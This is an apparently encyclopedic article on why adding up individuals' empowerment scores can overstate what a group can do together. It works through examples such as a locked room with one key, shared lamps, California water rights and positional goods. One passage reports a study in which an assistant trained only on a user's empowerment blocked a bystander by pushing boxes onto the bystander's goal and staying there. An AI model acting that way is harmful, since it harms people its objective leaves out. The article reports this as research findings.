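# Incompatible and rival options in totals of human empowerment

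## Counting what people can do and adding it up

In artificial intelligence research, human empowerment is a measure of how much a person can do, or roughly how many different futures they could bring about by acting. Some researchers have proposed that an AI system should preserve or raise it. When the system's behaviour affects more than one person, researchers need a figure for the group, and the simplest way to get one is to measure each person separately and add the results. The total can include options that the people could never all use together.

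Ten people sit in a locked room with one key, which works once and lets exactly one person out. Each person has two options if the other nine stay in their seats, which are to take the key and leave or to stay. Two options amount to 1 bit of choice, so the total for ten people is 10 bits, even though at most one of them can leave. The example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. According to lecture notes from NYU, he used it to argue that workers can be free individually but unfree as a group. The arithmetic does not depend on whether that argument is correct.

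### Options, bits and rivalry

An option is an outcome that a person could bring about through some available action. It is reachable if some course of action leads to it from where the person is now, in the time allowed. Being in the street outside is a reachable option for someone with a working key and a minute to spare, but not if either is missing.

Choice is measured in bits. A choice among $k$ equally reliable options is worth $\log_2 k$ bits, so two options are worth 1 bit, four are worth 2, and eight are worth 3. A person with only one option has no choice and scores 0.

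Because the score is the logarithm of the number of options, the scores of independent choices add. Somebody who picks one of four doors and, independently, one of eight meals has 4 × 8 = 32 possible combinations, and $\log_2 32 = 5$, which is $\log_2 4 + \log_2 8 = 2 + 3$. The same arithmetic works across people. If Ann picks among four doors in Lisbon while Ben picks among eight meals in Oslo, and neither can affect the other, the pair can produce 32 combinations, so adding their separate scores gives the right total.

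Using the key to leave the locked room is a rival option, meaning that one person's use of it removes or reduces it for others. Cooking from a published recipe is non-rival. If the same ten people are in separate kitchens, each with the ingredients and a copy of the recipe, each of them can cook the dish or not. That is 1 bit per person and 10 bits in total, the same score as in the room. But in the kitchens all $2^{10}$ = 1,024 patterns of cooking and not cooking can occur, whereas in the room only eleven patterns can occur, because either nobody leaves or one of the ten does.

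The joint feasible set contains every combination of personal outcomes that can occur together. It has 1,024 members in the kitchens and 11 in the room, and a choice among 11 is worth about 3.5 bits. Adding up each person's bits gives 10 for both groups, so the totals alone don't show which group had the recipe and which had the key.

### Empowerment as a measure of influence

Counting by hand works for a key and a door. Outside such examples, actions often fail, and many lead to the same result. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire proposed a measure that handles both problems. They treated acting as a way of sending a message. The person chooses a course of action, and that action and the environment together produce a later state. They measured the person's influence by how much an observer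 of that state could learn about which action the person took. The observer learns nothing if every action leads to the same state, which means the person has no influence, and can identify the action exactly if each one leads to a different state.

Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into the future state. Engineers call this quantity the capacity of a channel, here the channel from actions to states:

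$$E = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,\,s} p(a)\,p(s \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s \mid a')}$$

Here $p(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $p(a)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$. The fraction compares how likely a state is after one action with how likely it is on average over all actions. The maximum is taken over every possible choice of $p(a)$, so $E$ depends on what the person could do, not on what they are likely to do.

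Suppose a person must go through one of four doors, and each door always leads to a different room. The best mix gives each door a probability of 1/4. After any given door, the matching room has a probability of 1, compared with 1/4 on average, so the fraction is 4 and its logarithm is 2. Empowerment is therefore 2 bits, which matches the count of four options. If each door instead leads to its own room nine times in ten and otherwise to one of the other three at random, empowerment falls to about 1.37 bits, even though there are still four doors and four rooms.

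Opening a door can also add nothing to a person's empowerment. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for robots that assist people, gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. One is too small for the person to get through, and another leads to the same place as its neighbour. Opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening the two useful ones.

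Simply counting actions does not work, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv explain in *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year. In their grid world, an agent can step in four directions or stand still. This gives 25 possible sequences of two moves, but those sequences end in only 13 different cells, so the agent's two-step empowerment is $\log_2 13$, about 3.7 bits.

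An agent's empowerment also depends on what the description of the state includes. On an empty grid, an agent with five moves has 5.93 bits of empowerment. Next to a box that it can push and whose position it can see, it has up to 7.79 bits, because the box's possible final positions also count as outcomes. A second agent next to the same box would get credit for those positions too.

Klyubin and colleagues ended their channel at the agent's own sensor, so they did not count influence that the agent could never perceive. Later work on assistance mostly uses the state of the environment instead. In the locked room, the two versions give the same result because anyone can see who has left. If the others sit still, each person has two actions with two distinguishable results, so each person's empowerment is 1 bit.

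### Why an AI system would need a total

The advice in the Hertfordshire papers was for a single animal or robot to keep its own options open, other things being equal. Helping someone else is a different task, and the obvious method is to work out what the person wants and assist with that. Du and colleagues tested what happens when the helper gets the person's goal wrong. In their simulation, heavy blocks hem in a person who is heading for a goal, and a robot can move the blocks but cannot see the goal.

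With the person boxed in at the centre of the grid, a robot that guessed the person's goal from two candidates succeeded in every trial when one of them was correct. The person reached the goal in 55% of trials when the true goal was missing from the robot's list, and in 50% when every cell was a candidate. In the failures, the robot had put a block on top of the goal, and the person then stood beside it and waited, which gave the robot no further evidence. A robot that raised the person's empowerment used no list of goals and succeeded in all 100 trials, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the robot guessed from two candidates that included the true goal.

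That evidence comes from one simulated person on a small grid. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason. It uses effective empowerment, which is the information a person's actions carry given how the person actually behaves, rather than the maximum they could carry. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, raising effective empowerment raises a lower bound on the person's average reward across many possible goals. The proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable. The even spread is a strong assumption, since people care far more about some outcomes than others, but it is reasonable when nothing is known about what someone wants.

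Two more recent proposals apply the idea to other kinds of system. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) has a coding assistant fill in the predictable parts of a program, so that the person can spend their effort on the decisions that shape it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats empowerment as a fallback: the less confident a system is about a person's preferences, the more it should favour keeping that person's future options open, including the option of changing their preferences.

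In all of these the system helps one person, but people usually live among others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in randomly generated grids and trained the assistant to raise only the user's empowerment. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, it lowered the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of the grids, depending on what it could do. In some grids it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and, unable to pull them back, stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. Its training did not discourage this because its objective did not include the bystander's losses.

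The natural fix is to count the bystander's empowerment as well. But an action may raise Ann's empowerment by 2 bits and lower Ben's by 1, and a system choosing between actions needs a way to rank them. It can rank them by a single figure for the whole group. Yang and colleagues tried the simplest version, training an assistant on the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Van der Heiden and colleagues had proposed that objective in 2020 to help cooperating agents coordinate.

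The most developed proposal for whole populations is in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025). Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear connection with attaining goals, and they replace it with a measure of roughly how many goals a person could attain, here called goal-attainment power. In easy cases, where a person can attain any one of $k$ goals for sure, both measures give $\log_2 k$ bits. The revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), requires the group figure to depend only on the individual figures. The group figure is not a plain sum, because Heitzig and Potham want a bit lost by someone with little power to weigh more than a bit gained by someone with a lot. Their individual figures also make some allowance for what other people are likely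 to do, unlike the 1 bit per person in the locked room.

Even so, a plain sum is easy to compute and counts everyone equally. It is also exactly right for people who cannot affect one another, like Ann in Lisbon and Ben in Oslo.

### Paris or London tonight

The 10 bits in the locked room include options that cannot all happen, but this alone does not make the total wrong, because the same is true of any choice. Ann can spend tonight in Paris or in London, so she has two options, worth 1 bit, even though she will not be in both cities. Similarly, a restaurant with thirty dishes offers more choice than a restaurant with three, even to a diner who will eat only one dish.

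The formula for empowerment already accounts for the fact that Ann can't be in Paris and London at once, because it is calculated over complete future states, each of which has her in one city. Counting 1 bit for whether she is in Paris and another for whether she is in London would give her 2 bits, or four combinations, including the impossible one in which she is in both cities on the same evening. Nobody measures a single person's choices this way, but adding up the scores of the ten people in the room does much the same thing. It counts 1 bit for whether each person leaves, so the combinations include the impossible one in which all ten leave.

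A defender of the sum can reply that each of the ten scores is accurate. Ann really could leave if the others sat still, and so could Ben. Leaving or staying is as ordinary a pair of alternatives as Paris or London, and adding up the scores doesn't imply that everyone could use their options at once. But the cases differ in who loses an option. Ann gives up Paris by her own choice when she goes to London, whereas if she takes the key, Ben can no longer leave, and he had no part in the decision. This raises the question of whether mutually exclusive options, which are no defect in one person's menu, become a problem when they belong to different people.

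## When the total exceeds what people can do together

Counting is enough to determine how far a total of mutually exclusive options exceeds what people can do together, whether or not adding them up is a mistake.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose person $i$ has a set $O_i$ of personal outcomes, such as leaving and staying, and that the set includes everything that could happen to that person. If any outcome for one person could go with any outcome for another, the group could produce every member of the product $O_1 \times O_2 \times \dots \times O_n$, which combines one outcome per person in all possible ways. The joint feasible set $J$ leaves out any combination that cannot occur, so it has at most as many members as the product:

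$$|J| \le |O_1| \times |O_2| \times \dots \times |O_n|$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log_2 |J| \le \sum_i \log_2 |O_i|$$

The left-hand side is the number of bits in the joint feasible set, and the right-hand side is the total from scoring people separately. The two sides are equal only if every combination can occur. A single impossible combination makes the total too large, though not by much if thousands of other combinations are possible.

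The excess is the difference between the two sides. It is zero in the ten kitchens. The locked room has 11 joint outcomes, so its excess is 10 − 3.46 = 6.54 bits, or about two thirds of the total. With $n$ people and one key, $J$ has $n + 1$ members and the excess is $n - \log_2(n+1)$, which is 0.42 bits for two people and 93.3 bits for a hundred. When $n$ is large, each additional person adds a full bit to the total but almost nothing to what the group can do together.

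Most of the 6.54 bits arise because each person's score assumes a different situation. Whether someone leaves carries a full bit only if leaving and staying are equally likely. If all ten people left with probability 1/2, five would leave on average, but the key lets out only one. If instead the 11 joint outcomes are equally likely, each person leaves with probability 1/11, and an observer's uncertainty about whether a given person leaves is only 0.44 bits. The ten uncertainties add up to 4.40 bits, which is still 0.94 bits above the group's 3.46 because they overlap. Someone who learns that Ann left also learns that Ben stayed.

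This is an instance of a general inequality for uncertainties, or entropies, which *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (Madiman, 2008) states for groups of any size. The uncertainty about a group is at most the sum of the uncertainties about its members, and at least the sum of what remains uncertain about each member once the observer knows about all the others. In the room, an observer who knows about nine people is unsure about the tenth only if all nine stayed. That leaves 0.18 bits per person, or 1.82 in total, so the group's 3.46 bits lie between 1.82 and 4.40.

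### Two switches on one lamp

Each person in the room has their own outcome, but people often act on one shared thing. For example, a staircase lamp might have a switch at the bottom for Ann and another at the top for Ben. Flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. Ann and Ben decide at the same moment whether to flip their switches, and if both do, the lamp ends as it began.

If the observer knows what Ben did, the lamp's final state reveals what Ann did, so Ann has 1 bit. By the same reasoning, Ben has 1 bit, and the total is 2 bits. But the lamp can only be on or off, so together they have 1 bit, and the excess is 1 bit.

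Now suppose Ben flips at random half the time and the observer cannot see his switch. The lamp is then on half the time whatever Ann does, so her score is 0 bits. If Ann also flips at random, Ben's score is 0 bits too. The total has dropped from 2 bits to 0 with no change to the wiring. The pair together still has 1 bit, because the lamp still shows whether exactly one of them flipped.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, analysed this case, which engineers call the XOR channel. They treated two agents in one environment as two people sending messages down one line. Each sender's rate has a limit, and so does the sum of the two rates. For the lamp, all three limits are 1 bit. Ann can use the whole bit if Ben leaves his switch alone, or they can take turns on different evenings and get half a bit each on average, but they can't have 1 bit each.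 Adding the two individual limits gives 2 bits because it ignores the limit on the sum.

### Why the joint figure lies between two sums

In the lamp example the pair's 1 bit lies between a sum of 0 and a sum of 2. The same ordering holds for any number of people who act independently. Let $A_i$ be person $i$'s action, let $A_{-i}$ be the actions of everyone else, and let $S$ be the state that results. Write $I(A_i; S)$ for the information, in bits, that $S$ gives about $A_i$, and $I(A_i; S \mid A_{-i})$ for the same quantity when the observer already knows what the others did. Then

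$$\sum_i I(A_i; S) \;\le\; I(A_1, \dots, A_n; S) \;\le\; \sum_i I(A_i; S \mid A_{-i})$$

The left-hand sum treats other people's actions as noise, and the right-hand sum treats them as known.

The proof starts from the chain rule, which splits the joint information into one term per person:

$$I(A_1, \dots, A_n; S) = \sum_i I(A_i; S \mid A_1, \dots, A_{i-1})$$

In each term the observer knows the actions of the people earlier in the list but not those of the people later in it. Because people act independently, Ben's action alone gives no information about Ann's. Together with the state, however, it may help the observer to work out what Ann did, and it can never hinder. So each term grows, or at least does not shrink, as the observer learns about more people:

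$$I(A_i; S) \;\le\; I(A_i; S \mid A_1, \dots, A_{i-1}) \;\le\; I(A_i; S \mid A_{-i})$$

Adding these up over everyone gives the result. For the lamp with two random flippers, the chain rule gives 1 = 0 + 1. Ann's action contributes 0 bits while Ben's is unknown, and Ben's contributes 1 bit once the observer knows Ann's.

The two sums can differ widely. *A Constrained Evolutionary Gaussian Multiple Access Channel Game* (Zhu, Tembine and Başar, 2018) gives an example in which three transmitters, each with a power of 25, share one receiver with background noise of 0.1. With logarithms to base 2, the paper's formulas give a lone transmitter $\log_2(1 + 25/0.1)$, or 7.97 bits per transmission, which adds up to 23.9 for three. Together, the three can send at most $\log_2(1 + 75/0.1)$, or 9.55 bits. If each transmitter's two rivals count as noise, each gets 0.58 bits, and the sum is 1.75. The first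 sum is therefore two and a half times the joint figure, and the second is less than a fifth of it.

The proof uses one set of action probabilities throughout, whereas empowerment is a maximum over those probabilities, and the ones that maximize one person's score may not maximize another's. Choosing them separately for each person can only increase the right-hand sum, so the upper half of the ordering still holds, but the lower half can fail. In the locked room, each person's score is calculated as if the other nine sit still and add no noise, and the ten scores sum to 6.54 bits more than the joint figure.

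Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) avoid that failure in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They treat the other agents' actions as noise and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of action probabilities at which no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing only its own probabilities. Every agent's score is then calculated from the same set of probabilities, so the sum cannot exceed the joint information. The agents interfere with each other in a simulation of two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. Agents of similar strength can both get their pendulums upright, but each generally has less empowerment than a strong agent has when it holds down a weak agent.

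### When the total is too small

The upper half of the ordering depends on people acting independently. The total may understate what people can do if they can agree on a plan.

Suppose Ann and Ben each pick a number from 1 to 4. If the numbers match, the door with that number opens, and otherwise nothing happens. When Ben has picked 3, Ann can either open door 3 or leave everything shut, which gives her 1 bit. Ben has 1 bit for the same reason, so the total is 2 bits. But together they can open any one of the four doors or none. Those 5 outcomes amount to 2.32 bits, so the total is 0.32 bits too small.

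This is consistent with the counting argument, which assumed that each person's list includes everything that could happen to them. With Ben on 3, door 3 is the only door on Ann's list. The list leaves out doors 1, 2 and 4, even though she could open one of them if Ben changed his number. The total stays at 2 bits however many doors there are, while the joint figure is $\log_2(k+1)$ for $k$ doors. The two are equal at three doors, and the gap grows as more are added. With a thousand doors, the joint figure is almost 10 bits.

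Ann and Ben must coordinate to use all 2.32 bits. If each picks one of the four numbers independently and at random, they match a quarter of the time and the result carries only 1.31 bits. By the ordering already proved, they cannot exceed 2 bits with any method of picking independently.

Capdepuy and colleagues studied the two-number version of this game, which engineers call the binary erasure channel. Its capacity is 1.5 bits when the two agents act independently and 1.585 bits when they coordinate. They also checked about 1.5 million small channels, with two actions per agent and four possible results, and found none in which coordination more than doubled the capacity. Searches with other sizes turned up no exception either. But the matching game with 16 numbers is an exception. The pair can reach 17 outcomes, or 4.09 bits, with a plan, but no more than 2 bits without one.

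A little coordination can also help a lot. In the two-number game, Capdepuy and colleagues calculated that 0.082 bits of shared information between the agents' actions produced a gain of 0.085 bits. Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2016), in *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC*, proved a stronger result for a class of channels that includes this one. If a helper can pass the senders a limited number of bits, the gain in capacity per bit passed grows without limit as that number shrinks towards zero.

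The total can be too small or too large in the same situation, depending on what is assumed about the other agent. In another of Capdepuy and colleagues' examples, two agents stand on neighbouring tiles in a corridor. Each can step left, step right or stay, but they cannot share a tile. By coordinating, they can reach six arrangements, or 2.58 bits. If each agent's score is calculated as if the other stays put, each can only step away or remain, and the total of 2 bits is too small. If the other is assumed to step away, each agent can reach three positions, and the total of 3.17 bits is too large. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell whether it is too small or too large without knowing what was assumed about other people.

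### Why reweighting the individual figures cannot repair the total

No formula can recover the joint figure from scores that take everyone else's behaviour as fixed, whether it scales down the inflated total or replaces the sum with an average, a minimum or a weighted sum that favours people with little power. Two small examples prove this.

In the first case, Ann and Ben each have a lamp with its own switch. In the second, they share a staircase lamp. In both cases, each person can choose between two results if the other's behaviour is fixed, so each has an individual figure of 1 bit. But the two separate lamps have four joint states, or 2 bits, while the shared lamp has two, or 1 bit. Any formula $F$ that takes only the individual figures as input must return the same number, $F(1, 1)$, in both cases, so it cannot match the joint figure in both.

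The cases differ in whether Ann's action affects the same thing as Ben's, and neither person's score reflects this. So no choice of weights can distinguish the cases, and neither can the number of people, since both have two.

Scores that account for other people's likely behaviour differ between these two examples. Heitzig and Potham average over the goals that others might have. If Ben is as likely to want the staircase lamp on as off, Ann gets her way half the time, whereas she always does with her own lamp. A formula could use the resulting difference in her score.

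The problem returns in a third example, where the two separate lamps are replaced by two broken ones that go on or off at random, whatever anyone does, and each person cares only about the lamp in front of them. Ann and Ben each get their way half the time, as they do with the staircase lamp. Yet together they have 0 bits of control over the broken lamps and 1 bit over the staircase lamp, which they can set as they like if they agree. Heitzig and Potham's group figure depends only on the individual figures, so it must be the same in both cases. They chose that restriction as an axiom and were not trying to measure joint control, so this is not an error in their derivation. But it does mean that averaging over other people's goals cannot fully replace information about what the group can do together.

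A measure based on everyone's actions at once does separate the examples. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) uses one as a training reward, called "joint empowerment", which is a single capacity rather than a sum of individual ones. It is at least as large as any one agent's empowerment but can be smaller than the sum, as the staircase lamp shows.

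### Summed power in constant-sum games

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021), a forum post by Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, gives a related result for rewards instead of bits. It extends POWER, which is roughly an agent's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, from one agent to several. For one agent, POWER is the best expected reward the agent could get, averaged over the goals it might have.

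With several players, the best available reward depends on what the others do. Stavrianos and Turner use a Bayesian game, in which each player $i$ receives a type $t_i$ at random, which settles what that player finds rewarding, and then all players act at once. A strategy profile $\sigma$ specifies how every player acts for every type, and $\sigma_{-i}$ is the part of it that covers everyone except $i$. If $f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})$ is the reward that player $i$ can expect from action $a_i$, then

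$$\text{POWER}(i, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right]$$

So each player's figure assumes that this player does as well as possible while everyone else carries on as $\sigma$ prescribes.

The theorem is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number $c$ for all types and actions. For a Bayesian constant-sum game with some strategy profile $\sigma$,

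$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i, \sigma) \ge c$$

with equality if and only if $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium, which here means that every player's strategy is a best response to the others' for every type.

The best reward a player could get is at least what the player's actual strategy earns on average. Summing over the players shows that total POWER is at least the total expected reward, which is $c$ in a constant-sum game. The two are equal only if the players are in equilibrium, meaning nobody could do better by changing their own strategy.

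The post illustrates this with chess between two beginners. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so $c = 0$. Either player could win by playing optimally against the other's beginner moves, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. The post says the reward lost through a mistake is "double-counted", because the player who made the mistake could have played better and the opponent could have exploited it.

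A small change turns the locked room into a game of this kind. Suppose exactly one person always gets out, getting out is worth 1, and a lottery picks that person from those who reach for the key, or from all ten if nobody does. Then $c = 1$. While everyone sits still, any one person could reach for the key and be certain to get out, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 10. Once everyone is reaching, nobody can do better than keep reaching, which gives a one-in-ten chance of getting out. Each person's POWER is then 0.1, and the total is 1.

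The result surprised Turner, who had expected the total to be constant however people played. In the comments on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that total POWER rises as everybody plays worse, and suggested instead measuring "useful power", a player's share of the total. Turner replied that this would make a varying quantity look constant, and that the variation is real because better play leaves less for others to exploit. Turner's reply holds for each player's figure, which describes an opportunity that player has. But the group still could not collect the total, since in the room with the lottery no way of playing yields more than 1.

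The theorem covers only games in which one player's gain is always matched by others' losses. A follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats it as the limiting case of a more general link between how far players' interests agree and how scarce POWER is, but offers that link only as a hypothesis. Within constant-sum games, the excess over $c$ depends on how people behave and disappears when everyone responds as well as they can. The 6.54 bits in the original locked room remain even if all ten people reach for the key, because each person's score is calculated as if the other nine stayed seated.

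## Shared resources, positional goods and first claims

Much as in the invented case of the locked room, options clash when people draw on one stock, compete for places in one ranking, or could each take something that only the first taker will get. In all these cases, the total exceeds what people can do together. The cases differ in how fast the excess grows with the number of people and in whether more supply would remove it.

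### Drawing on one stock

Suppose Ann and Ben share a tank holding 10 units of water, and each can take any whole number of units from 0 to 10. If Ben takes nothing, Ann has 11 options, or 3.46 bits, and likewise for Ben if Ann takes nothing. Adding these gives 6.92 bits, or 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of amounts. But a pair is possible only if the two amounts add up to 10 or less. Ben has 11 possible amounts if Ann takes 0, ten if she takes 1, and so on down to one if she empties the tank. That makes 66 possible pairs, or 6.04 bits, so the sum of the separate figures is about 0.87 bits too high.

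If ten people share the same 10 units, each still scores 3.46 bits and the total is 34.6 bits. But there are only 184,756 ways for ten people to take at most 10 units between them, which is 17.5 bits, so the total is 17.1 bits too high.

The excess is much smaller if the tank is bigger. Suppose the tank holds 50 units and each of the ten people can still take up to 10. Their claims add up to 100 units, twice what the tank holds, yet the excess is only 0.94 bits. Replacing each amount $a$ with $10 - a$ turns any set of amounts that would overdraw the tank into one that fits. So at least half of all the combinations are feasible, which means the excess is at most 1 bit. The same argument works for any number of people if the tank holds 5 units per person. If the tank holds 20 units for the ten people, so that claims are five times the supply, the excess is 9.8 bits.

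Claims on a shared resource can total several times the supply. In California, an appropriative water right lets its holder divert a stated amount of water from a river. In *100 years of California's water rights system*, Grantham and Viers (2014) added up 12,621 of these rights and compared them with a model of the rivers' natural flow. The rights came to about 400 billion cubic metres a year, roughly five times the state's average runoff.

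That ratio overstates the rivalry, because a large part of the volume is for hydropower, and water that has driven a turbine can be used again downstream. When Grantham and Viers excluded the rights that serve only hydropower, the remaining rights in the basin of the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, the hub of the state's water system, were about three times the average natural outflow. Rights exceeded the natural supply on 16 of the 27 major rivers and reached 861% of it on the San Joaquin River.

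More recent figures also show claims well above supply. In *Coming Clean* (2024), the campaign group California Water Impact Network quotes a state draft in which appropriative rights total five times the average natural outflow of the whole Bay-Delta watershed. The group calls the difference "paper water". The gap is smaller for contracts to deliver water. According to the State Water Board's *Hydrology and Water Supply* (2026), contractors in Southern California have State Water Project contracts for about 2.6 million acre-feet a year and receive about 1.7 million on average. An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.

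*Overallocation, conflict, and water transfers* (Owen, 2014) gives several reasons why large gaps on paper may overstate the conflict. Many holders take less than their rights allow. Some of the water a farm diverts drains back into the river, where the next farm can divert it again. And the law ranks claims by age, so in a shortage the holders of newer rights must stop first. In the tank example, a rule that Ann goes first would decide who gives way, but it would not add to the 66 pairs that can occur.

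Owen also gives reasons why the gap may understate the conflict. Some water must stay in rivers for fish, so people cannot legally take the whole flow. The comparison uses average years, and it leaves out groundwater pumping and the rights of riverside landowners, both of which reduce the water available.

### When few people use their claims at once

Banks routinely issue more claims than they could pay on one day. Suppose ten people each have £100 in a small bank, which has lent out £700 and keeps £300 in cash. Each depositor can withdraw the £100 today or leave it, which is one bit each and 10 bits in total. But the bank can pay at most three of them, so only 176 patterns of withdrawal are possible. That is 7.46 bits, and the total exceeds it by 2.54 bits. If each depositor withdraws on one day in twenty, independently of the others, more than three turn up on only about one day in a thousand.

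A larger bank with the same proportion of cash has a bigger excess and is safer. With 1,000 depositors and enough cash for 300, the excess is about 123 bits. If an average of 50 depositors withdraw each day and they decide independently, the chance that more than 300 will come on the same day is negligible. The excess depends on how many combinations of withdrawals are impossible, but it doesn't account for how likely depositors are to attempt one, which determines their risk.

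In a bank run, people stop deciding independently. A depositor who hears that others are withdrawing has a reason to withdraw before the cash runs out, and each person who joins the queue gives the rest a stronger reason. If all ten depositors come on the same day, only three get their money, although each of the ten could have withdrawn on a quiet day.

A drought has a similar effect on water claims, because it raises everyone's demand at once and shrinks the supply. Grantham and Viers (2014) wrote in a blog post that over-allocation had caused little concern in California because most years brought enough runoff to go around. In their paper, they estimate that rights for uses other than hydropower total about five times what people withdraw from rivers and lakes. They also write there that over-allocation "is not necessarily a problem" where the authorities track rights accurately, because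 junior holders can give way in dry years and most holders can take their water in wet ones. California's records fell well short of that standard. In the 2014 drought, the state ordered every user in some watersheds to cut back, which Grantham and Viers say would have been unnecessary if the state had known who was using what.

The League of Women Voters of California (2026) considers the equivalent of a bank run, in which every holder of a water right "turns on the taps" at once and tries to draw the full amount. Holders of senior appropriative rights do not have to share, so the shortage falls on junior holders.

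On the Colorado River, the ratio of claims to supply is much lower than in California, but people use more of what they claim. According to the University of Arizona (2025), allocations total 16.5 million acre-feet a year, while the river's flow averaged 14.8 million between 1906 and 2017 and about 12.4 million between 2000 and 2018. Claims therefore exceeded the long-run average flow by only about 11%. Even so, according to *The Colorado River*, published by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), people have taken an average of about 1 million acre-feet a year more than the river provided over the past 25 years.

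The supply has kept falling. Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) puts the natural flow at Lees Ferry, a measuring point in Arizona, at 10.3 million acre-feet a year over the last seven years. ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026) reports that Arizona loses 760,000 acre-feet a year, or about 27% of its total supply, under the federal plan for 2027 and 2028. A modest excess of claims has therefore done serious harm on the Colorado, although a far larger excess did little harm in California for decades.

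### Places in a ranking

More rain would ease a water shortage, but a strict ranking can only ever have one person at the top. Suppose an exam will rank ten people from first to tenth with no ties. If each person could reach any of the ten ranks, each has $\log_2 10$ = 3.32 bits of empowerment, and the total is 33.2 bits. But the exam has only 10! = 3,628,800 possible orderings, which is 21.8 bits. The excess is 11.4 bits, or about a third of the total.

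The calculation of Ann's 3.32 bits holds the other nine's study hours fixed, not their ranks. If their ranks were fixed, only one would be left for her, and she would have no choice. When she studies harder and rises from tenth to first, each of the others drops one place. In the locked room, by contrast, Ann's leaving takes away the others' option to leave, but they stay in the room, as they would have if she had stayed too.

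The excess also has a different source. In the room, most of it came from scoring each person as equally likely to leave or stay, which could not be true of all ten at once. In the exam, if all orderings are equally likely, each person is equally likely to get any rank, so everyone can have the full 3.32 bits of uncertainty at the same time. The whole excess comes from overlap between the ranks, since somebody who learns nine of them already knows the tenth.

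The economist Fred Hirsch, in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, part of his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), argued that the scarcity of positional goods becomes more important as societies grow richer. He separated a material economy, which can keep producing more goods, from a positional economy of goods that economic growth cannot make more plentiful, such as unspoiled places, status and power. Raising everyone's income would make these positional goods more expensive without giving everyone a better chance of having them.

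Ugo Pagano, another economist, thinks Hirsch used one name for two different things. In *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, Pagano restates a definition from a 1999 paper on power. An unspoiled beach is an ordinary scarce good, because one person can enjoy it alone, and probably enjoys it more that way. Nobody can have power alone, because it must be held over someone else. Status also requires other people, so Robinson Crusoe had none before Friday arrived.

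Pagano defines a positional good by how much of it other people consume when one person consumes a unit. Others consume nothing of a private good, such as a sandwich, one unit each of a pure public good, such as clean air, and minus one unit of a pure positional good. For some goods, the amount is positive for some people and negative for others. National security is a public good within a country, but it can make a rival country less secure by the same amount, which is how arms races start.

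Markets supply too little of a public good because buyers ignore the benefit to others. By the same reasoning they supply too much of a positional good, because buyers ignore the harm. For a pure positional good that affects everyone, Pagano's condition for the best amount is

$$MRS_i - \sum_{h \neq i} MRS_h = MRT$$

Here $MRS_i$ is how much of an ordinary good person $i$ would give up for a little more of the positional good, $MRS_h$ is how much person $h$ would give up to avoid the matching loss, and $MRT$ is how much of the ordinary good it takes to produce the extra positional good. Suppose an hour of exam tutoring costs £30 and is worth £50 to Ann, only because it would lift her above people who would together pay £40 to stop that happening. The net benefit to the group is £10, which is less than the £30 cost, but Ann buys the hour anyway because it is worth £50 to her. If everyone does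 the same, the ranking may end up as it began, with ten people each £30 poorer.

Education is only partly a positional good. A nursing course teaches people to nurse however many others take it, but it also ranks them higher for a job that any one of several applicants could fill. Pagano reports Hirsch's argument that people may overinvest in education when only their relative level counts for the position they want. The part of education whose value doesn't depend on rank adds no excess. Suppose each of the ten candidates can also choose whether to learn a skill, and assume for simplicity that this choice is independent of the exam ranking. The total rises to 43.2 bits and the joint figure to 31.8. The excess is still 11.4 bits, but it is now about a quarter of the total rather than a third.

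Fixing everybody's place in a ranking removes the excess. Pagano contrasts agrarian societies, where birth largely settled power and status, with industrial ones, where people can gain them through wealth and education. If birth settles all ten ranks, each person has one option, so the total, the joint figure and the excess are all 0 bits. Opening the ranks to competition creates 21.8 bits of choice that the group really has, along with 11.4 bits of excess. Pagano argues that people invest too little when effort cannot raise anyone's status, and too much when everyone is trying to get ahead.

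### Options that last until someone takes them

The locked room also shows how a total changes over time. Before anyone moves, the total is 10 bits and the joint figure is 3.46. Once Ann has used the key, nobody can choose between leaving and staying any more, so both figures are 0, not counting anything Ann can now do outside. Only one of the 10 bits was hers, and the other nine belonged to people who each lost a real option, although at most one of them could have used it.

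With several keys, the total gives little warning that the options are running out. Suppose there are three keys, each of which lets one person out:

| People who have left | Keys left | Summed total (bits) | Joint figure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 7.46 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 5.52 |
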